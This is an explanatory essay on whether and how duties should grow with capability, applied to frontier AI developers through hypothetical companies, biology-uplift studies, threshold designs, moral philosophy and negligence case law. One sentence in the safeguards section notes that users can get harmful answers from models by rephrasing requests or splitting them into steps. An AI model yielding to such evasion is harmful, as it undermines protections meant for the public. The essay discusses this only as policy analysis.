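# Legal and ethical duties that scale with an actor's capabilities

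## What it means for a duty to grow with capability

A scaling duty is an obligation that becomes stricter or broader as the person or organisation under it gains power or takes control of something more powerful. The idea is old. People expect more of a surgeon at a roadside accident than of a bystander, and more of someone who keeps a tiger than of someone who keeps a cat. In recent years governments, companies and researchers have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 the United States, more than two dozen other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to a "proportionate" approach to governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interpretation, that what a government demands of an actor should match the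 risk the actor poses. There is little to object to in this general principle, but people disagree about what the obligations should be proportionate to and how to measure it.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, release chatbots in the same week. When a user asks for help with a dangerous biological procedure, Alder's chatbot gives confident advice that fails at several steps, while Birch's can guide a novice through the whole procedure. Neither company wants anyone to use its product this way. Does Birch owe the public more than Alder does? If so, does it owe more testing, more secrecy, more money for victims, or a decision to keep the chatbot off the market?

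Real chatbots have moved some way from Alder's towards Birch's. In the summer of 2025 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading chatbots. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 without, so the chatbots made no detectable difference to the main result. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks. At one planning stage, which took no manual skill, 31 of the 60 chatbot users who got that far chose the wrong materials or method, and the chatbots had frequently given wrong advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12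 completed the task. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that novices using newer models would also get further in the laboratory, but the finding concerns only the models' advice.

### How a developer builds, tests and releases a model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with smaller sets of chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point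 operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

More training compute has generally meant a stronger model, but the link has weakened. Developers now also get large gains by letting a model compute for longer when it is used. They can also train a cheap model on a strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

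A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a given ability. Some evaluations give the model exam questions, which is cheaper than putting people in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The models working alone often did better still. A regulator who relied on computer tasks would have placed the chatbots of the period much closer to Birch's than one who relied on laboratory studies.

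A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, restrict who may use a model, and protect the weights against theft. None of these safeguards is completely reliable, and users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the safety filters off, so it measured what the models could do for a novice but not what the public versions would have done.

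How much of this protection lasts depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are closed, people use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer then cannot recall the model, and others can more easily remove its safeguards and use it where nobody is monitoring.

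A developer may also keep a model to itself. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let these versions run code on company servers or launch new training runs. The most capable version of a model may therefore be one that customers never use.

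### Four things that go by the name of capability

"Whoever can do more owes more" covers at least four principles, because "can do more" may refer to any of the following.

- **The ability to prevent harm.** Birch can block a suspicious user, add a filter or withdraw its chatbot.
- **Knowledge and skill.** Birch may employ biologists who know what its chatbot can do, or could find out in a week.
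- **Resources.** These are money, staff and computing power, whatever the company happens to spend them on.
- **The power of the thing controlled.** Birch's chatbot can take a novice through the procedure, and Alder's cannot.

In AI policy, "capability" usually has the last of these meanings. A "capability threshold", for instance, is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Arguments for scaling duties nonetheless shift between the four meanings, which would be harmless if what they describe rose and fell together.

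An organisation's size need not match the capability of its AI. Suppose Alder is a conglomerate with 200,000 employees and a mediocre chatbot, while Birch has 40 people and a brilliant one. A rule that counts employees puts the heavier burden on Alder. Bommasani and colleagues warn against this outcome, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organisation that built a hugely influential model. They add that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also fairly small by head count, whereas a size rule could catch enormous companies in other industries that were only trying AI out. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues instead that statutes for frontier AI should cover large AI developers, rather than particular models or uses. This position is closer to that of Bommasani and colleagues than it looks, because they object to the customary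 measures of business size, which ignore what is specific to AI, and a rule for large AI developers need not use those measures.

Control can also change while power stays the same. If Birch publishes its model's weights, the model is as powerful as before, but Birch can no longer stop anyone from misusing it. A duty based only on the ability to prevent harm would then shrink just as the danger grew. Anyone who wants to tie the duty to control therefore has to apply it to the decision to publish, when Birch still has control.

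Tying duty to knowledge raises a similar difficulty. If Birch owes more because it knows what its chatbot can do, it had a reason not to find out, and Alder, which never ran a test, owes less even if its chatbot turns out to be worse than anyone thought. The usual solution is a separate duty to find out. That duty would matter most for models used internally, since, as Kwon and Casper point out, regulators have no independent way to learn which such systems exist or what they can do.

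### The shapes a scaling duty can take

Whichever sense of capability a rule uses, its drafters must decide how the duty rises with capability. The simplest form is a single threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. A tiered rule has several thresholds, with a set of duties between each and the next. On a continuous scale, every increase in capability adds to the duty. A relative level depends on how an actor compares with others rather than on a fixed number.

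An example with invented figures shows how these differ. Suppose a regulator scores every chatbot from 0 to 100 on how far it can get a novice through hazardous tasks, and the duty requires the developer to spend a certain amount on safeguards each year. An update raises the score of Birch's chatbot from 59 to 61.

| Shape | Rule | Duty at 59 | Duty at 61 | Cost of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
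| Single threshold | $20m from a score of 60; nothing below | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Staircase | $2m from 20, $6m from 40, $12m from 60, $20m from 80 | $6m | $12m | $6m |
| Continuous scale | $0.2m per point | $11.8m | $12.2m | $0.4m |
| Relative level, best rival at 70 | $20m if within 10 points of the best | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Relative level, best rival at 75 | The same | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the single threshold, two points cost Birch $20 million and the next 39 cost nothing. That gives Birch a strong reason to hold its chatbot at 59, or to look for a test on which it scores 59. Once the chatbot is past the threshold, Birch has no reason to stop. A post on the forum LessWrong, *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, criticizes American drug law for the same reason. The mandatory minimum sentence for cocaine jumps to five years at 500 grams and stays there until five kilograms.

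Mistakes also do more harm where the jumps are larger. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a legal relationship "smooth" when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, and "bumpy" when a gradual change sometimes alters the output dramatically and sometimes does nothing. Putting a line slightly in the wrong place makes the result slightly wrong under a smooth law, but can make it badly wrong under a bumpy one, such as the border between manslaughter and murder, Kolber's main example. In Birch's case, if the true score is 61 and a noisy test returns 59, the public loses $20 million worth of safeguards under the single threshold and $0.4 million worth under the continuous scale. Capability evaluations are noisy enough for this to matter. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, reach the compatible conclusion that sharp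 lines are widespread in tax law, but sliding scales are frequently feasible and often serve its goals better.

There is a reasonable case for duties that rise at set thresholds rather than continuously. Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that some differences are differences in kind, such as the one between holding drugs for oneself and holding them to sell, and that a published bright line costs much less to enforce. Dangerous biology may involve such a difference, since a chatbot that takes a novice through four stages out of five is not obviously four-fifths as dangerous as one that takes the novice through all five. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with chatbots did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, yet were no more likely to finish the core sequence. A duty tied to partial progress would therefore have risen, but one tied to completion would not.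 The researchers make a fair argument for counting partial progress, because people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. Whether a duty should rise continuously or at thresholds depends on how harm increases with the capability score, which nobody knows for most dangerous abilities.

A relative threshold solves a different problem, which is that fixed thresholds become outdated. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed a certain compute threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, although none had in 2023. Maldonado prefers the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

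The table shows the drawback. If Birch stays at 61 while its best rival improves from 70 to 75, Birch's duty falls from $20 million to nothing, even though its chatbot is as useful to a poisoner as before. One can defend that result by arguing that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. But that defense works only if the poisoner could really have used the rival's model instead, and a stronger model behind good filters is a poor substitute for a weaker one with open weights.

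### What it is that grows

Money was a convenient stand-in. The obligations that people propose to scale are more varied, and they do not all bend the same way.

Care is the most general of these duties and concerns how cautious a developer must be in everything it does with a model. Testing is more specific and can range from an afternoon of exam questions to an eight-week trial. Security means protecting weights and systems against intruders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a security requirement in nearly all of them. Security matters even before release, because a thief can take an unreleased model.

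A duty to disclose can grow in how much a developer must reveal, to whom and how fast. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use in-house. They also weigh the risks of disclosure in each category. They are right to, because an exact account of what Birch's chatbot can do would also interest people who want to misuse it. More capability can therefore call for fuller reports to a regulator and more guarded ones to the public.

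Liability differs from all of these because it applies after the harm. A legislature could let Birch choose its own precautions but make it pay for a wider range of injuries, or pay even where it had been careful. A duty to refrain, the most restrictive kind, forbids the developer to publish the weights, to release the model or, in the strictest version, to train it at all.

How a duty can grow with capability depends on what it requires. Hours of testing, spending on security and the size of a damages award can rise smoothly. Duties to refrain mostly cannot. Birch either publishes its weights or keeps them closed, and publication is irreversible, so a duty not to publish needs a capability threshold. One developer may therefore reasonably face several duties that scale in different ways. "Birch owes more than Alder" might mean that Birch must test ten times as long, tell the regulator twice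 as much, and keep its weights closed, while the two companies face the same rules on compensation.

### Three triggers

A rule also needs a trigger, the fact that makes a duty apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, compares the three main options.

- A capability threshold switches the duty on when a model shows a described ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen, and it is the kind most common in companies' own safety frameworks.
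- A compute threshold switches it on when training takes more than a set number of operations, a resource measure that several AI statutes use, some of them together with the developer's revenue.
- A risk threshold switches it on when the estimated likelihood and size of the harm pass a stated level, which is the most direct link to what the public cares about and, for frontier AI, the hardest of the three to estimate.

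## Whether greater ability creates greater moral duties

All three triggers rest on the assumption that whoever has more of something owes more. Philosophers have debated this assumption since at least the early 1970s, mostly in discussions of famine, pollution and poverty. The best-known arguments for it start from power, but each needs a further premise to establish a duty, and the choice of premise matters a good deal for AI developers.

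### Four arguments from power to duty

Peter Singer wrote the most famous of these arguments in November 1971, when a cyclone, a civil war and constant poverty had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) rests on two premises. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. A weaker version of the principle requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thinks even this version would transform ordinary life, because it makes no allowance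 for distance or for how many other people could help.

Singer's principle is the same for everyone, but it requires more of people who can do more. Someone with £100,000 to spare can prevent more suffering than someone with £100, and can give more before the sacrifice becomes comparable to the suffering it prevents. Ability affects how much a person must do, but the reason for the duty is that suffering is bad.

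Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, gave power a larger role. *The concept of responsibility* (Jonas, 1981) argues that technology has changed the nature and scope of human action and that an ethics must match the types and powers of action it governs, so philosophers must review their ethics and perhaps revise it. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) makes the historical case that human action has changed. For most of history, people could plough and fish without damaging the earth or the sea as a whole, and morality could cover only dealings between people alive at the same time. Now that people can damage the entire biosphere, it has become something "we must be responsible for because of our power over it".

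Jonas's main book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, appeared in German in 1979. Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017) identifies its further premise as the claim that humanity ought to go on existing, and its model case as the newborn, whose helplessness is enough to oblige whoever can care for it. Chernilo sums up the position as "we must because we can". But Jonas's "we" is humanity, and he wrote that the aggregate matters here, not the individual doer. The argument may well show that a species able to wreck its planet has a duty not to, but it doesn't establish how to divide that duty between two chatbot companies. Chernilo similarly objects that Jonas's universalism obscures social and political differences and leaves open how much people alive today should sacrifice for those to come.

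Robert Goodin's theory, set out in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), is easier to apply to particular actors. It holds that people have duties to everyone who is vulnerable to their choices, not only to those they have made promises to. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on the book, gives the central formula, that an agent is specially responsible for protecting other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, what the agent does. Because vulnerability in this sense is a relation, it can rise when only one side changes. If an update enables Birch's chatbot to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, everyone a poisoner could reach becomes more vulnerable to Birch's decisions about filters and access, even if they have never heard of Birch. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*,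 finds the same idea in Jonas. Earlier theories made subjects answer to a holder of power, such as God or the sovereign, whereas Jonas makes the powerful answer to the vulnerable.

Iris Marion Young's premise is that everyone whose actions contribute to processes that produce injustice shares a responsibility to help change those processes. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses the example of the clothing trade, in which a single American retailer, J.C. Penney, had contracts with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Nobody can trace one shirt buyer's purchase to one worker's injury, so the usual test of liability, which requires a voluntary act that caused a particular harm, picks out only factory owners and local officials. In a 2004 essay on labor justice, Young names three things to consider in deciding how much each person should do: connection, power and privilege.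 Large retailers such as Gap and Benetton can influence factory conditions, so it is reasonable to expect more of their executives than of a student who buys a shirt. The student still has some extra responsibility, because a privileged person can adapt to change without serious hardship. Young concedes that powerful actors often have the most to gain from leaving things as they are, in which case weaker ones may have to press them.

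### Why "can" does not imply "ought"

In each of these arguments, a duty depends on something besides power: suffering for Singer, the continuation of human life for Jonas, other people's dependence for Goodin, and participation in an unjust process for Young. The slogan "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, does not make power sufficient for a duty either. It means that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. It does not follow that people ought to do whatever they can, and that claim is plainly false, since people are able to do many things that are wrong.

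The principle that "ought implies can" means only that a developer's duties are limited to what it can do. If Birch hires ten biologists, it can do more, so that limit loosens. But its duties grow only if there was already a reason to do something it could not do before, such as checking whether its chatbot's advice on pathogens would work.

Jonas comes closest to asserting the converse. Chernilo quotes him as writing that, for a being that can have responsibility, "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition for the actuality". But Jonas means the capacity for responsibility itself, which distinguishes people from tigers but does not rank one company above another. Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, goes further and infers that responsibility expands in proportion to our influence over the world. However, someone who chose the color of every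 billboard in a country would have a great deal of influence and not much to answer for, because little of moral importance depends on those colors.

### Dividing a duty among several people

When many people could help, the practical question is which of them should. The political philosopher David Miller discusses this in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). One possible answer is the capacity principle, which assigns responsibility for fixing a bad situation according to each agent's ability to do it. In *The Capacity to Aid*, Ballivian (2019) gives the intuitive case for the principle, that the strongest swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. But Ballivian also reports Miller's objection that capacity conflates how effectively an agent can help with how much of a burden helping would be. Suppose the strongest swimmer has a weak heart,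 and a slightly slower one would reach the child a few seconds later at no risk. The most effective rescuer is then not the one who would bear the least burden. The two chatbot companies differ in the same way if Alder is a conglomerate and Birch has 40 employees. Birch is far better placed to fix its own chatbot because it holds the weights, but Alder could pay for the work more easily.

Miller's alternative is a "connection theory", which holds that several kinds of link to people in need can make someone responsible for helping them. In a thesis at the Central European University, Dzah lists six such links in the 2007 version of the theory. Three concern the origin of the problem: having caused it, being morally to blame for it, and being answerable for it as the outcome of one's choices. The others are having benefited from the problem, belonging to the same community as the sufferers,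 and having the capacity to help. Dzah reads Miller as giving all six equal weight.

The obvious worry is that a capable outsider may have to remedy harm that someone else caused. *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, by Brooks, objects that on Miller's theory states that are to blame for deprivation they caused elsewhere may escape the duty to remedy it. This is because Miller puts relief ahead of blame. In a passage that Brooks quotes in a later discussion, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue. Having the nearest capable person act first and billing the culprit afterwards would keep that priority and meet much of the objection, except when the culprit is dead, bankrupt or unknown.

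Climate change is the best-studied case of whether greater ability creates greater duties. Simon Caney's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010) compares two principles for sharing the costs. The polluter-pays principle assigns them to whoever caused the emissions, while the ability-to-pay principle assigns them to the wealthy because they are wealthy. Caney starts with the polluters but finds that they cannot cover all the costs, partly because many of them are dead and partly because some of the living are poor and emit to meet basic needs. He divides the remainder by ability to pay, with a larger share for people whose wealth came about unjustly.

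Suppose the bill for climate damage is $100 billion. Living polluters who can afford to pay caused $50 billion of the damage, people now dead caused $30 billion, and very poor people caused $20 billion. Under Caney's combination of contribution and ability to pay, the polluters pay the first $50 billion and the wealthy pay the rest, including some who emitted very little. Assigning the bill by contribution alone would leave half of it unpaid or charge it to the poor, while going by ability alone would treat a rich polluter no worse than an equally rich person who never polluted. Caney's combination avoids both results and seems the better view. States have written something like it into climate treaties as differentiated duties. Applied to AI, it would make Birch pay first for harm done with its own chatbot. If someone did the harm with a model whose developer had gone out of business, there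 would be a case for a fund to which the richest companies paid most.

### Objections to duties based on ability

Suppose Alder has done nothing wrong but employs the only engineers who could stop an attack that someone has planned with Birch's chatbot. Many people would hesitate to say that Alder must step in, because it did not create the danger. Singer would say that it must if doing so required only a modest sacrifice. The pond case supports this, because the passer-by should rescue the child despite not having pushed the child in. Young's theory separates responsibility from blame, but it helps less here than it seems to, because it covers only those who take part in the process that causes the harm, which excludes pure bystanders.

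Another objection is that duties based on ability are unfair. A duty to rescue drowning people, for example, falls on those who made the effort to learn to swim and exempts those who didn't bother. This hardly matters in a single emergency, but it matters more when the same actor is asked to help repeatedly, as a company widely known to be good at stopping attacks would be.

That leads to the objection that such duties ask too much. Singer accepts that, as the world is, the principle would have us working full time to relieve great suffering, and regards this as a criticism of our ordinary standards. Others look for a limit, and the most attractive one is a fair share. By Singer's figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost £464 million, or £5 each from about 93 million people, so on this view no one has to give more than £5. Singer replies that the argument works only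 if everyone else gives £5, and they will not. If 10 million people give £5 each, they raise £50 million, but they would need to give £46.40 each to cover the cost. Singer accepts that people who give later owe no more than what is still needed after others' gifts.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that helping others is a shared project in which no one has to sacrifice more than they would if everybody did their part. He thinks it would be unfair to make those who comply take up the slack, even when most people do not comply. This limit is hard to accept in an emergency. If two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks off, the other's fair share is one child, yet hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to leave the second child in the water. According to Young, Goodin takes the opposite view, that people may have to make up for the laxity of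 others. Young argues that feeling overwhelmed by moral claims is no reason to reduce them to a comfortable size. The Carnegie Council's summary of a talk by Young presents power and the other considerations as ways to help someone who "cannot do everything about all things" choose what to do.

Limiting each person's duty to a fair share is reasonable for a large, steady burden such as foreign aid, but it becomes much less convincing as the harm gets closer, more serious and easier to prevent.

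Another objection is that people can avoid duties that come from ability by staying unable. A company that never hires a biologist, for example, will never have to give expert warnings about biology. This is a tolerable weakness in a duty to help. Nobody has to train as an oncologist because cancer patients need help, and only people who take a post such as lifeguard have to keep up the skills for it.

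The objection has less force against actors who already have the relevant power. Jonas argues that when people's actions reach far into the future, they have a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale, and ignorance no longer excuses them. Because people can usually affect more than they can predict, he adds that this duty includes recognizing their own ignorance. A developer could meet this demand by treating a model as possibly dangerous until someone has tested it, which would remove most of the advantage of not testing.

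### Helping people and endangering them

A swimmer or passer-by who sees someone drowning in a pond can remove a danger they did not create, while someone who drives a petrol tanker through a town creates one. The rescuers and the driver may all owe more than other people do. The rescuers' duty to help grows with their ability to help, and the driver's duty not to impose risk grows with the danger the driver creates.

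An actor's ability to help and the danger it poses can vary independently. Suppose that each year 100 of Birch's users want to poison someone, and that Birch's chatbot gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding where they would otherwise have failed. The expected number of extra poisonings is 0.01 a year. If an update raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.1. Birch has become ten times as dangerous with the same staff and money as before. If Alder doubles its workforce and leaves its chatbot unchanged, it can help more people without endangering more.

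Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong to impose a risk, particularly when no harm results. On a simple cost-benefit view, a risk is acceptable if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. This would allow a factory to give one neighbor a serious chance of dying so long as thousands of strangers gained a little. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to risks to their health or property. Other considerations can override this right. An absolute right would forbid nearly all of ordinary life, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. For Hansson, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic may pass this test, since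 people put at risk by other people's journeys also make journeys or depend on deliveries.

A sceptic can still say that a risk that never leads to harm wrongs nobody. John Oberdiek answers in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk takes safe options away from people whether or not the harm arrives. This is convincing for someone who has to move house to get away from a leaking depot, but less so for someone who never learns of the danger. The dispute makes little difference to what a developer should do beforehand. Nobody knows at that point which risks will lead to harm, so the care has to be proportionate to the risk.

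The earlier objections apply differently to duties to help and duties not to endanger others. "Ought implies can" excuses a weak swimmer from attempting a rescue, but it rarely excuses endangering others, because people can nearly always refrain. A driver who cannot control a tanker, for example, could have left it parked. A large enough sacrifice ends Singer's duty to help, but a haulage company that cannot afford brakes still has to stop running trucks. Murphy's objection to taking up the slack does not apply, because a person who drives carefully among reckless drivers is only doing what they already owed.

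A duty that grows with danger also improves incentives, because a company can lighten the duty by building something less dangerous or by controlling it better.

### Which kind of duty an AI developer has

An AI developer's central duty is of the second kind. Birch chose to train a dangerous chatbot when it could have trained a weaker one or none, and the people whom a poisoner might reach had no say in that choice. The duty is of this kind whether or not Goodin is right that special duties can arise without any voluntary act. It has both a voluntary side and a side that comes from vulnerability, as *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another post on Goodin's work, argues many special responsibilities do.

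The most serious objection is that Birch poisons nobody. The user makes a free and criminal choice to do so, and we do not usually hold a knife-maker responsible for a stabbing. The user is certainly more to blame, but one party's blame does not cancel another's. Young argues that the guilt of thugs whom factory managers hire to beat workers does not absolve the companies that sell the clothes. The comparison with knives also weakens as the product contributes more to the crime. A knife adds little to what an attacker could already do, but a chatbot that enables a novice to produce a pathogen provides nearly all of the necessary ability. It seems fair to say that enabling harm is less bad than doing it, but that the duty to prevent it still grows with how much one enables and how easily one can foresee the misuse.

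Developers can also point to benefits, since even people who never use a chatbot may one day take a medicine that researchers found with its help. This is the right sort of defense under Hansson's condition, but it has to hold for the people exposed to the risk, not merely on average. It is more persuasive for a general assistant with modest risks than for a function that helps with pathogens, because a developer can often restrict that function and keep most of the medical benefit. A developer may also argue that its model adds little marginal risk because a rival would have released an equally dangerous one anyway, but it would need evidence for that.

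Duties to help still apply. If Birch's biologists notice a dangerous flaw in Alder's chatbot, Birch should tell Alder, for the same reason that the passer-by should wade into the pond. A rich company may also have a duty to support research on defenses against pathogens that it did nothing to create. These duties grow with skill and money, though a fair share may be a sensible limit on the more routine ones. They give some moral support to rules based on a company's resources, but they don't mean that a company with more resources must take more care with its own model. A conglomerate of 200,000 people with a mediocre chatbot may owe the world more help than Birch does, but it doesn't have to be more cautious with its model.

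The level of caution should therefore depend on danger, which depends on safeguards and the manner of release as well as on capability. Capability deserves special attention because it determines how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail. A developer's skill and money affect how it can make its model safe, and may oblige it to exceed the minimum level of safety when it could easily do so, but a lack of them does not lower that minimum. If Birch's 40 employees cannot make their chatbot acceptably safe, they should not release it, and if they also cannot protect it from theft, they should not build it.

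## How courts adjust the duty of care to skill, knowledge and danger

Courts have treated danger and incompetence in a similar way for almost two centuries, mainly through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. *Blyth v Birmingham*, an English case of 1856, concerned a water company whose fire-plug leaked after a severe frost. Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a "prudent and reasonable man" would not. The standard of care is the level of caution that such a person would show.

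Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, describes the negligence standard as uniform across the population and rarely varying with each actor's skills and dangers. Its wording is the same for everyone, but the care it requires scales when a judge or jury decides what would have been reasonable in the circumstances. A reasonable person takes more care with a tiger than with a cat, and a reasonable surgeon does things at a roadside accident that a reasonable bystander would not attempt.

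### Extra skill counts, but a lack of it is no excuse

In the 1830s a man named Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire. According to the judgment in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), people warned him repeatedly over five weeks that the hay might catch fire. Menlove, who had insurance, said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The hay caught fire, and the fire destroyed two cottages belonging to his neighbor.

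In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), the defendant's lawyers argued that he should not be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence" if he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. Chief Justice Tindal replied that this would be no rule at all, because people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet. A neighbor whose cottages burn down also suffers the same loss, however poor the defendant's judgment.

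Courts in most American states compare a disabled person with a reasonable person who has the same disability (Caldwell 2024). Courts also compare children with other children, but an American child who drives a car, or does something else dangerous that is normally for adults, must meet the adult standard. In England, the Court of Appeal held in Nettleship v Weston (1971) that a learner driver owes the same care as an experienced one. Allowances for inexperience tend to disappear once the activity endangers other people, so a small AI company may struggle to use its inexperience as a defence.

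Above-average skill affects the duty of care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Section 12, quoted in *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, includes skills or knowledge beyond those of most people among the circumstances that a court considers. A doctor who knows more about a drug than other doctors do must therefore use that knowledge. Wisconsin courts apply the same principle to drivers of heavy trucks.

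The law holds experts to the same standard as everyone else, reasonable care, but a reasonable person with expert knowledge would do more. Extra skill therefore matters only where it bears on the risk. Because Birch has biologists, a court would expect more care from it when users ask about pathogens, but not when it maintains its elevators.

If those biologists report that the chatbot can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, a reasonable company in Birch's place would act on the report. Alder has no biologists to write such a report. But people who practise a trade must have the ordinary skill of that trade, so the lack of biologists helps Alder only if a reasonable chatbot developer would also have gone without them.

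Courts consider what a defendant ought to have known as well as what it knew, which weakens a company's incentive to stay ignorant. They cannot remove that incentive, because a victim can much more easily show a jury an internal report than prove that a test nobody ran would have found a problem.

### When a defendant's means matter

In February 1961 lightning set fire to a 100-foot redgum tree on Goldman's land in Western Australia. Goldman cleared and watered the ground around the tree, and the next day a tree feller cut it down. Goldman could then have put the fire out with water, but he left it to burn out. On March 1 the wind rose to 20 miles per hour, the temperature reached 105 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fire spread to the neighbors' properties.

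In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council held Goldman liable for a fire he had not started. His duty depended on his knowledge of the hazard, his ability to foresee the consequences of leaving it alone, and his ability to stop it. This comes close to the capacity principle that Miller discusses, but the judges also used capacity to limit the duty. Because such a hazard is "thrust upon" a landowner, they thought it unjust to demand physical effort or spending beyond the landowner's means. The standard is what can reasonably be expected of the landowner "in his individual circumstances".

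The Court of Appeal adopted the same approach for England in *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979), in which an unstable mound of earth threatened houses in Bridgwater. The Trust refused a neighbor's offer to pay half the cost of making the mound safe. A large fall followed a few weeks later, and the Trust lost the case. E-lawresources' *Leakey & Ors v National Trust* quotes Lord Justice Megaw's view that the duty depends on "the particular man - not the average man", including his means where the work is expensive. A wealthy landowner might have to build a retaining wall when a pensioner would only have to warn the neighbors. Fea's *Means Test Liability* calls this a subjective standard of care.

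Goldman got this allowance, but Menlove had built his own hazard and so did not. This matches the distinction between a duty to help and a duty not to endanger others. A company that trains a dangerous model has, like Menlove, created the hazard itself, so it should not be held to a lower standard for being small or short of money.

The means-based rule would suit a web-hosting company that finds a stolen model running on its servers. A host with three employees might meet its duty by shutting down the server and calling the police. One of the largest cloud companies might also have to search for other copies and warn its competitors.

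### How much care a danger calls for

The best-known test for the amount of care comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, leaked and sank with a cargo of flour. The bargee, the employee who looked after it, had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

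B < P × L

Hand concluded that it was fair to expect a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours in such a busy wartime harbor. Section 3 of the Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, includes the same three factors without the algebra: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Juries usually weigh these factors without multiplying anything.

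An example with invented figures shows how the formula requires more care as capability grows. Suppose each chatbot has 100 users a year who want to poison someone, and a poisoning causes a loss of $20 million. A filter that costs $500,000 a year would prevent 90 percent of the poisonings. Since the filter does not remove the whole risk, its cost should be compared with the loss it prevents.

| | Alder's weak chatbot | Birch's strong chatbot |
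|---|---|---|
| Chance that it enables a given user to succeed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected poisonings a year | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss a year | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss the filter prevents | $180,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Is it negligent to omit the $500,000 filter? | No | Yes |

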